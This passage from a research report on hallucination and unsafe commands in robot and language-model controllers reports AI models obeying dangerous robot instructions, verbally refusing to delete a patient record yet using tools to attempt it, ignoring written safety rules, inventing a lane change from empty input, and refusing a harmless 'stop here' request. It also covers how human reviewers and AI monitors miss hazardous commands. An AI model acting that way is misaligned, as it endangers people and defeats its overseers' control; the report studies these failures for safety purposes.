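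Larger experiments have had mixed results. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit on how many modes a smooth policy can cover, and reports tests of policies trained on four simulated navigation tasks. On two tasks with 16 modes each, the policies changed relatively slowly between modes, produced many invalid paths in the transitions, and succeeded in 47 and 41 percent of runs. On the two tasks with fewer modes, the policies changed much more sharply between modes, produced almost no invalid paths there, and succeeded in at least 99 percent of runs. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of image generators and similar models, proved a related limit but found that diffusion models did not suffer from it in experiments.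 L is the steepest change anywhere in the ball, so a network that is steep only at the border between two modes can make the guaranteed minimum very small.

### The precision barrier: collapse, fold or hallucinate

Tight tolerances make acceptable actions hard to produce even when there is only one mode. Soh and Lim use the example of grasping a mug from the side. They describe a grasp by seven numbers for position, height, tilt and direction, but ideal grasps differ in only two respects, the height and the angle around the mug. In the other five dimensions, the grasp must be right to within a tolerance δ. The acceptable grasps therefore fill a thin tube around a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, and the tube's volume is proportional to δ⁵. Halving the tolerance leaves 1/32 of the volume, so the policy must concentrate its actions up to 32 times as densely to keep its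 success rate.

A policy that spreads its actions smoothly over the whole space cannot do this. For d numbers per action, k directions of free variation and an allowed hallucination rate η, the policy must satisfy

N · σ⁻ᵈ ≥ c · (1 − η) · δ⁻⁽ᵈ⁻ᵏ⁾,

where c is a constant that depends on the task and the noise. N counts how many separate noise values can lead to the same action, and σ is the smallest factor by which the network scales distances near the target. As δ approaches zero, the policy must either fold, sending more and more noise values to the same action, or collapse, squeezing a whole region of noise into a tiny region of actions. If it does neither, it hallucinates.

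In theory, flow matching cannot fold because each of its steps is reversible, so it has to collapse. It can spread this shrinking over many steps. If no step may shrink any distance by more than a tenth, each halving of the mug's tolerance raises the minimum number of steps by about five. In a second toy experiment, on simulated mug grasps, tightening the tolerance sharply increased the hallucination rate of both kinds of model. With more steps, each step needed to shrink distances less.

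"Barrier" is a strong word for this result, since a good policy should collapse when only one narrow set of movements works. Soh and Lim acknowledge this, and add that collapse makes the noise less useful for later optimization. The theorem also assumes that the policy's actions are spread out with a finite density, so it doesn't cover a policy that always gives the same action in the same situation. The definition of hallucination includes the requirements of the task, so a gripper that stops slightly too far from a mug counts as a hallucination even though the movement breaks no physical law.

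Robot benchmark results support the idea that repeated refinement helps with precision. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies, which predict one action directly, and found clear differences only on a few tasks that demand high precision. A simple policy with two refinement steps performed about as well as a flow policy with nine. The two-step policy used no noise when running, so its success cannot confirm a theorem about noise.

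### The horizon barrier: many steps in a row

A long task requires a series of actions that all leave the goal within reach. For a task of T steps, let γ_t be the highest probability, in any state from which the robot can still finish in t steps, that its next action is valid and keeps the goal reachable in the time left. Then

P(success) ≤ γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γ_T.

If every γ is at most 0.999, a 1,000-step task succeeds at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37 percent. A 99 percent success rate requires a rate of about 0.99999 per step.

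This calculation counts only irrecoverable errors as failures. A robot that drops a cup but has time to pick it up again can still reach its goal. The 0.999 must therefore be the chance of avoiding an irrecoverable error, which is usually much higher than the chance of making the ideal movement. Soh and Lim report no measurement of this chance. Their bound follows from multiplying conditional probabilities and would also apply to a human operator. It shows how small failure rates accumulate, but cannot show that a particular controller has a failure rate above zero.

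Grouping actions into chunks reduces the number of decisions. A 1,000-step task in chunks of 50 needs 20 decisions, and with a 0.999 chance of getting each one right, the limit on success rises to 98 percent. However, a chunk is harder to get right than a single step. At 0.95 per chunk, the limit is 36 percent, about the same as without chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that chunking can keep errors from growing exponentially under some conditions. But *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found in simulated and real-world tests that having fewer decisions does not explain why chunking works.

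### Which controllers the results cover

The topological barrier that Soh and Lim found applies only if the noise has no gaps, the network is continuous, and the policy uses at least two disconnected modes in the same situation. A controller that always passes the kitchen island on the left can have a hallucination rate of zero, and so can a conventional motion planner that checks each path against an accurate map before the robot moves.

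The language model at the waterworks is also outside this class, because it chooses among separate fragments of text. The barrier would be irrelevant to its task anyway, because at a given water flow, any chlorine dose between two safe doses is also safe.

Robot policies may meet the third condition less often than is commonly thought. Pan and colleagues tested flow policies in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as pushing a T-shaped block when left and right were equally good, and found that the sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing the random noise with zeros barely changed the success rates on the three tasks they tested. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common sets of simulated demonstrations averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 modes. When they built a real task in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, the regression policy averaged the two and never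 succeeded. They leave open whether large collections of real robot data contain many such choices.

Using the same noise every time does not fully remove the problem, because the policy may still go left for some camera views and right for others. If its movement changes continuously with the camera view, and the obstacle still separates the two routes for the views in between, then by the same path argument the policy will steer into the obstacle for at least one of those views.

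### Designs that avoid the barriers

The most direct way around the topological barrier is to choose a route before generating the movement. *VFP* (2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a network whose parts specialize in different modes. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) describes an older design, BeT, that chooses a cluster of similar actions and then adds a continuous correction. Each part of such a policy can stay within one mode, so it need not cross the gap between modes. The choice can still be wrong. A model that samples its choice usually gives every option some probability, including a blocked route. Soh and Lim acknowledge that a discrete choice shifts the burden to the planner that makes it.

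*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single network but gives each mode its own source of noise, centered in a different place. An operator can choose the mode by choosing the source, and in tests the robot followed the choice up to 100 percent of the time. The sources are still Gaussian and overlap far from their centers, so the topological proof still applies, even if the probability of an in-between action becomes tiny. The proof would not apply to sources with a real gap between them.

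Covering more modes can also lower a policy's success rate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) restored a balance between left-hand and right-hand movements that a standard diffusion policy had lost, but success fell from 75 to 60 percent on one real-robot task and from 100 to 90 percent on another. This fits the trade-off between variety and reliability, but does not show that in-between actions caused the failures.

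Another remedy is projection, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Projection breaks the continuity that the topological proof needs, because the nearest safe path jumps from the left side of the island to the right as the proposed path crosses the middle. For precise tasks, Soh and Lim suggest projecting onto the set of feasible contacts, for example with a low-level controller or touch sensors.

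A projected action can be safe but useless. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) compared several methods on a simulated robot arm that had to take a cube from a shelf among obstacles missing from its training. The paper's own method projects an action, adds noise in proportion to how far the projection moved it, and runs the policy again, repeating these steps until the policy itself proposes a safe action.

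| Method | Task done without collision | Runs with a collision | Network evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Redraw up to 100 times until safe | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| Project, add noise, run again | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

Projection moved the arm away from the obstacles, but often away from the cube too. A more common method, gradient guidance, steers the policy while it is still removing noise, using a running estimate of the final action. When the policy could go either left or right around an obstacle, that estimate is the average of the two paths, which can lead straight through the obstacle. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested their method on a real arm, with 20 trials per method, and it again did better than projection. They have not proved that the loop always finds a safe action.

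Stricter enforcement can bring violations to zero in a test. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a safeguard to π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, that shortens any flow step that would leave the permitted region. In a simulated task, the share of safe steps rose from 78 to 100 percent, while successes fell from 13 to 11 out of 30. Computing a chunk took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.07. The safeguard relied on the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. A real robot has to estimate where obstacles are, as the arm in the *CS-Pi* test did from camera images, and even a correct projection can end in a collision if those estimates are wrong.

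Replanning helps with long tasks because the robot carries out only the start of a chunk, observes the result and computes a new chunk. This makes many errors recoverable and so brings the success rate per step closer to 1, although the rates still multiply across steps, which is the cause of the horizon barrier. Dividing a long task into stages and checking the result of each has a similar effect, as long as the checks are reliable.

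### What current robot models already use

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* describes replanning as common practice, and every diffusion and flow-matching policy has step-by-step refinement built in. Discrete choices have been used less consistently. Early VLAs predicted movements as discrete tokens, but *ActProbe* (2026) describes diffusion and flow matching as now mainstream, so the topological barrier again applies to many current models. Some newer systems combine the approaches. Soh and Lim list π*0.6, a later Physical Intelligence model, among the designs that use discrete tokens, and many VLAs have a high-level planner that could choose the route.

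Methods for enforcing constraints are much less established. *Physical AI*, the October 2026 survey, notes that policies of this kind can represent several strategies without averaging them but do not guarantee physically feasible actions. Researchers have mostly added that guarantee from outside the policy or through further training. *ActSafeGuard* (2026), for example, enforces constraints on flow-matching policies by describing the permitted actions as a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region that included both ways around a kitchen island would also include paths through it, so another part of the system has to pick a side first.

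## How often do current models issue wrong or unsafe physical commands?

A model can issue an unsafe command for at least four reasons. It may get a fact wrong, such as treating a full cup as empty. It may have the facts right but choose a bad action, such as carrying a full cup over a laptop. It may carry out a sound plan badly and knock the cup over. Or it may follow a dangerous instruction. Only the first leads to a hallucination-driven control error, but most published tests mix it with the other causes, so their error rates don't measure hallucination alone. Those rates range from zero to 100 percent, depending on what the researchers tested.

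### Recognizing danger

ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests whether models recognize physical danger, but no robot moves during the test. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) started from injury reports by American hospitals, such as one about a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. AI models turned these reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers.

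GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 percent of the written scenarios. They were worse at predicting the effects of actions, with best scores of 74 percent on whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66 percent on how severe an injury could still follow. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower at recognizing risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

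Another 164 images tested whether models stay within a robot's own limits. In a typical case, the robot can carry 10 kilograms per arm and 20 with both, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of the answers broke the stated limit. Some of these errors are probably factual mistakes, such as misjudging an object's weight, while others are failures to apply the rule. Further training that included just 200 such examples helped considerably, and a Gemini robotics model trained this way broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

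A successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests something closer to actual control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it measures whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains for the new reasoning model in following safety instructions and in tests with people nearby.

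A model can also miss a danger even when it has every relevant number. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios with invented readings from air, heat, noise and vibration sensors. Each model answered every scenario six times. When a single reading was over its limit, the models compared it with the limit correctly in 97.5 to 100 percent of cases.

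In 20 of the scenarios, several readings were close to their limits but none was above. For substances with similar effects on the body, occupational safety rules add up each concentration C as a share of its limit L:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ.

A total above 1 is a concern. In one scenario, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapors were each at about 80 percent of their limits, for a total of about 3.2. The models typically listed every reading as safe and declared the room safe. They scored between 0 and 21 percent on recognizing that the situation called for precautions, and between 0 and 59 percent on recommending the right action.

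These scores probably exaggerate the problem. To get full marks for recognizing a hazard, a model had to give both its verdict and its reasons, and the same models scored only 2 to 24 percent on that question even when one reading was plainly over its limit. The sum also may not apply to gases and particles that affect the body in different ways, and Iqbal recommends that a specialist check the expected answers. The prompt contained all the readings, so the test measures judgment rather than belief. A short program that computes the sum would have flagged all the chemical cases.

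### Spoken driving commands

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which software transcribes a driver's words and a language model chooses a script that would control the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5.

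GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please", saying it could not assist. In another run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane. This is close to a pure hallucination-driven control error, because the model ordered a specific maneuver with no transcribed words to support it.

Some answers also came too late to be useful. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 86 meters in that time. The slowest response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds, long enough for the same car to travel almost 3 kilometers.

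The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program in 57 to 70 percent of cases. The mismatches are not necessarily errors, because the keyword program is itself unreliable. For example, it responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, as did all four models. Feakins and colleagues present the study as proof that such failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do.

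### Obeying dangerous instructions

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,403 robot scenarios that contain explicitly dangerous instructions. The models carried out between 9 percent (GPT-5.2) and 69 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the dangerous instructions. Claude models were among the safest on the benchmark's tests of harmful text, so a model's caution in conversation did not carry over to robot commands.

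One group of scenarios involves unlabeled substances, hidden objects and ambiguous instructions, where a false assumption could easily cause harm. The rates for this group ranged from 4 to 74 percent. However, the benchmark mainly measures obedience rather than whether a model interprets its situation correctly.

Refusal also depends on how obvious the harm is. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Four of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials.

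### Harm from ordinary requests

Honest requests can be harder for a model, because nothing in the words signals danger. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark in which language models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In more than half of the tasks, the request is reasonable and the danger comes from the scene or from something the user said earlier. For example, a user asks for a cup to be moved to a coaster, and a laptop lies in between. People judged whether each run was harmful, safe and complete, or safe but incomplete. Harm included potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

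| Model | Harm in simulation (276 runs) | Harm on the physical arm (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 runs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 runs |

The models did worst on tasks that required planning around a hazard, which depends mostly on judgment. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had just entered the target basket. Part of the harm caused by GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movement, which reflects a lack of skill.

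False beliefs are harder to find in these results. The nearest cases come from tasks that require the model to remember something from an earlier round. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one. Apart from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, the models made no other errors of this kind, which by a rough count means at most 2 failures in about 140 runs without added safeguards, well below the overall harm rates. Even in these two runs, the model may have had the fact in its history and ignored it.

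Zhu and colleagues also added safeguards by giving the model written safety rules and having a second, faster AI model review the task, each action and certain irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper. In simulation, harmful runs fell from 31 to 0 for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 25 to 16 for Gemini 4 Argon, which sometimes appeared to ignore the rules. The reviewer is itself a model that estimates how safe an action is, so this safeguard is probabilistic rather than an independent safety mechanism with fixed rules.

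GPT-6 Astra did far worse in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), which tested it and two related models controlling a simulated arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some requests sounded harmless but were dangerous in the scene, such as wiping a power strip with a visibly wet cloth. On these tasks, the models reached an unsafe state in 71 to 100 percent of cases and never refused or asked for confirmation. There were apparently only 17 such cases, so a single case changes a model's rate by about 6 percentage points.

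GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes on these requests rose from 71 percent at low reasoning effort to 94 percent at high effort. The other runs avoided harm only because the model tried the task and failed, so a more skilled model with the same judgment would have done more damage.

The gap between 11 percent and 94 percent for the same model is probably due largely to the choice of tasks. Sun and Zhang expect the model to stop or ask when it cannot carry out a request safely, whereas many RoboRisk tasks can be completed safely. Both teams also chose tasks that were dangerous, so neither figure is an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do harm in an ordinary kitchen or factory.

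### Drift over many steps

Physical work takes many steps, and a model can abandon a safe decision along the way. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls this safety drift. The study tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on only four tasks, none involving a physical device. The models could read and write files and run code, with up to ten turns per task.

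In one task, a user asked the model to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six then used the tools anyway. In one run, the model read the database several times and then tried to run code to delete the record. The scoring was strict and counted even opening the file as a violation. The request was malicious, so this failure is not a hallucination-driven control error. It still matters for control systems, because a refusal in words does not stop the next command unless the surrounding software treats the refusal as final.

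Yu and colleagues use "operational hallucination" to mean that a model keeps repeating an action although the task is finished or nothing changes. One of the seven models calculated an average profit correctly, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. They say the term does not imply that the model has false beliefs. The study ran each model only once on most tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

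The harm a repeated command does depends on whether it sets a value or changes it by some amount. Setting a chlorine dose to the same value ten times has the same effect as setting it once, but raising the dose by 10 percent ten times multiplies it by about 2.6. The doubled speed increase on Hofmann and colleagues' test bench was a small error of this second kind.

### How fast the rates have changed

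Robots have quickly become better at completing tasks. In the best-known recent result, Parada reported that Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96 percent success rate with car parts. 凤凰网 adds that Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, and that success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports larger gains on some tasks. Success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, which the robot still failed to do almost half the time.

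General-purpose language models are improving at the same work. On four tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, *Inspect Robots* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Claude Opus 5. Precision and speed are still problems. Zhu and colleagues cite a Robocurve test in which GPT-6 Astra usually placed a block in a bowl but did poorly at inserting puzzle pieces. They also cite an NVIDIA evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than the robot model π0.5 but took about 285 times as long per call.

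Safe behavior has improved less consistently. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the share of dangerous instructions carried out fell from 54 percent for GPT-4o to 9 percent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 59 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 69 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 58 percent, compared with 13 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A plant that upgrades to a newer model can expect more skill but cannot assume the model will be safer.

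### Documented incidents

Few public reports trace physical damage or injury to a model's hallucination. Jindal and colleagues noted in 2025 that data on physical accidents caused by AI were scarce, and partly for that reason they built their benchmark from ordinary human injuries.

The best-documented cases come from laboratories, and most involve poor control of movement. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both drove the robot's arm into the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the robot's wrist camera. The team left GPT-6 Luna out of the main physical tests to protect the robot and its operators. They also cite earlier tests in which GPT-6 Astra damaged hardware. In a clearer example of a mistaken command, GPT-5 dropped a minus sign on Hofmann and colleagues' test bench, which made a motor speed up when it should have slowed down but caused no reported harm.

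The small number of reports is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Few models control safety-critical equipment, and Neubauer and colleagues found no published study of one doing so in a building. Accident records may also miss the cause. An investigator can see that a pump delivered too much chlorine, but needs the model's inputs and outputs to tell whether the model misread the log, followed a bad instruction or received a false reading.

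### Task failure and dangerous failure

Zhu and colleagues recorded both task failures, in which the job did not get done, and dangerous failures, in which the equipment did harm or could have. They found that the rate of one does not reveal the rate of the other. They tested two commercial robot-control services in 39 simulated runs each, on a smaller set of tasks. The Dream API achieved a safe success in only 28 percent of its runs but never did harm, while PokeBot's RoboAPI had no safe successes and did harm in 59 percent.

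A robot can also complete its task dangerously. GPT-6 Astra delivered the cup of milk to the right basket, so a test that checked only the cup's final location would have counted the run as a success.

Caution can make dangerous failures harmless, but the work still does not get done. With the added safeguards, four of the models did no harm on the physical arm, and each succeeded in 11 of 13 tasks. All four failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. They often declined to start or stopped partway, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Stopping is acceptable for a kitchen robot, but at the waterworks, a model that stops setting the dose can create a hazard.

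The 96 percent success rate with car parts is therefore a poor measure of safety. If the robot picked one bracket a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Dropping a bracket may delay work by a few seconds, and putting one in the wrong slot may hold up the line or send it to the wrong car. Hitting a worker with the arm would be far more serious, but the published figure counts all failures alike.

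Benchmarks of dangerous situations have a different limitation. They estimate how often a model goes wrong once a hazard is present, whereas a plant needs to know how often a command is hazardous overall. If hazardous commands arise only in such situations,

P(hazardous command) = P(dangerous situation) × P(model goes wrong in that situation).

Suppose that one command in 1,000 at the waterworks is issued when a misleading log entry or reading could prompt a harmful dose, and that the model orders that dose in one of every ten such cases. One command in 10,000 is then hazardous, as in the running example. A test like RoboRisk can help estimate the one-in-ten rate if its tasks resemble the plant's work. The one-in-1,000 rate depends on how often the plant's logs and sensors are misleading, which its operators would have to find out from their own records.

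## What does a human reviewer catch, and what gets through?

Several reviewers at the waterworks share the job of approving or rejecting one command a minute around the clock, or 525,600 a year. If one command in 10,000 is hazardous, about 53 a year could harm people. Each reviewer works eight-hour shifts of 480 commands and sees a hazardous one about once in 21 shifts, or roughly once a month. The example assumes that reviewers miss 20 percent of the hazardous commands, so 10 or 11 would get through each year if nothing else checked them.

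To catch a hazardous command, a reviewer has to complete five steps:

1. Notice that something about this command is different.
2. Understand the state of the plant well enough to know what the dose would do.
3. Judge that the command is wrong, even if the model's explanation reads well.
4. Decide to reject it, and know what to do instead.
5. Act before the harm is done.

If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of completing each step after the ones before it,

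P(catch) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅.

A reviewer who completes each step 95.6 percent of the time catches 80 percent of hazardous commands, as in the example. A single weak step limits how many they can catch. A reviewer who notices only a quarter of the hazardous commands can't catch more than a quarter, however good their judgment is.

The effect of a reviewer's distraction depends on whether a command needs approval before it takes effect. At the waterworks it does, so distraction delays the command. A car that drives itself under supervision carries out the command unless someone intervenes, so a distracted supervisor lets it through.

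### Noticing something that almost never happens

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch. His subjects spent two hours looking for occasional signals on a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have found it.

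*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, goes further, concluding that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic system with an audible alarm must monitor it. "Cannot" is too strong for a drop of about 10 percent, but the advice is sensible for a plant that runs all night. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a log doesn't help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer who clicks "approve" 480 times a shift could easily do so without noticing what they are approving.

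Research on rare targets is closer to the reviewer's task, because the searcher has to give an answer for every item. In 2005, Wolfe and others described the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarizes the usual explanation. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

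The figures most comparable to the waterworks come from a game in which players searched for illegal items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could collect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these in only 27 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

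Hazardous commands make up 0.01 percent of all commands at the waterworks, well inside the ultra-rare range. If the reviewers did as badly as the players, about 38 of the 53 hazardous commands would get through each year instead of 10 or 11. The comparison is loose, since the players had little at stake and a chlorine dose is easier to read than a cluttered picture. But the players' results also depended on how rare each item was. Hazardous commands come in several kinds, such as an outdated log entry, a dropped minus sign or a misread unit, and each kind is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

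Some misses are slips that people can correct. In one laboratory task, searchers who had a chance to change their last answer caught mistakes they had made by responding too quickly. The waterworks could give its reviewers the same chance by waiting a few seconds after each click before sending the command to the pump.

False alarms help explain why people become reluctant to report anything. Suppose the waterworks' reviewers catch 80 percent of hazardous commands but also reject 1 percent of sound ones. They then reject about 42 hazardous commands a year and about 5,255 sound ones, or 14 a day, so fewer than one rejection in 100 is correct. For half of the rejections to be correct, the reviewers could reject only about one sound command in 12,500. A reviewer who keeps hearing that the rejected dose was fine will learn to approve more commands, and approving them will almost always be correct.

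### Understanding the plant and judging the command

A reviewer who notices an odd command still has to work out whether it is wrong. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to build up a set of predictions and decisions about the plant. Someone who only approves commands has less reason to do this, and has very little information to work with when a quick response is needed.

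Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a chlorine line starts to leak, the model may raise the dose slightly every hour to keep the reading steady. Every command looks reasonable by itself, and the reviewer sees a problem only when the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, but hallucinations are plausible by definition.

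Bainbridge also raises a more basic objection to human review. Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask a person to decide which of its decisions are acceptable. She calls this an impossible task. Her objection is strong where checking a decision takes the same skill as making it, but many checks are easier. A reviewer who could not calculate the best dose can still see that it has doubled while the flow and the chlorine level have stayed the same.

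People who are able to judge a command may still not judge it independently. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when the person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when the person follows wrong advice. Automation complacency is a related failure to monitor a machine closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. A waterworks creates these conditions if its reviewer also has to answer phone calls between commands.

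Unlike older automation, a language model supplies a fluent argument for each command. The experiment described by Bengio and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can make such arguments more convincing without making them more accurate.

A reviewer can also miss an error because they lack the information needed to detect it. The proof by Taukoor and colleagues about the light curtain applies to people as well as models. A person who sees only the text of the command cannot tell the safe case from the unsafe one, however careful or experienced they are.

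### Deciding to overrule the machine

A waterworks reviewer who rejects a dosing command must still decide whether to keep the old setting or choose a new one, which takes skill that review alone does not maintain. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a year approving commands may perform like a beginner. The reviewer is also likely to have to take over in abnormal conditions, when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

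People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She describes pure monitoring as a boring job that carries great responsibility but gives no opportunity to acquire or keep the skills it demands. Switching to manual let the operators keep their skills and status, but it also removed whatever the automation did better.

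### Acting in time

A low-level controller may run a thousand cycles a second. If a person takes three seconds to respond to an alarm, the controller completes 3,000 cycles before they respond. A person therefore cannot approve individual motor commands and can review only slower decisions, such as a new target level or a route.

Bainbridge sorts failures by speed. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down manually. For somewhat faster failures, operators can practice a response on a simulator until they can do it without thinking. If a failure develops within a few seconds and gives no warning, the system must respond automatically, whatever it costs. If an automatic response is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. At the waterworks, a minute is plenty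 of time to read one command, but it is difficult to do that 480 times in a row.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the risk of relying on a person to intervene in the last few seconds. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. It struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data and cabin camera in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

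| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes a collision course and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
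| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded its record of the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. The software also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Until the last moments, it treated the woman as standing still or traveling along the next lane, and it kept driving. The error came from perception software, not a language model, but it still counts as a hallucination-driven control error.

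Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognize the danger and take over, although the car gave her no alert. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked at the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

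About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car sounded an alert that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With the same reaction time and at least one more second for braking, she would have needed an alert at least four seconds before impact to stop the car. At that point the software still predicted no collision, and a person who waits for a system's warning cannot correct an error that also prevents the warning.

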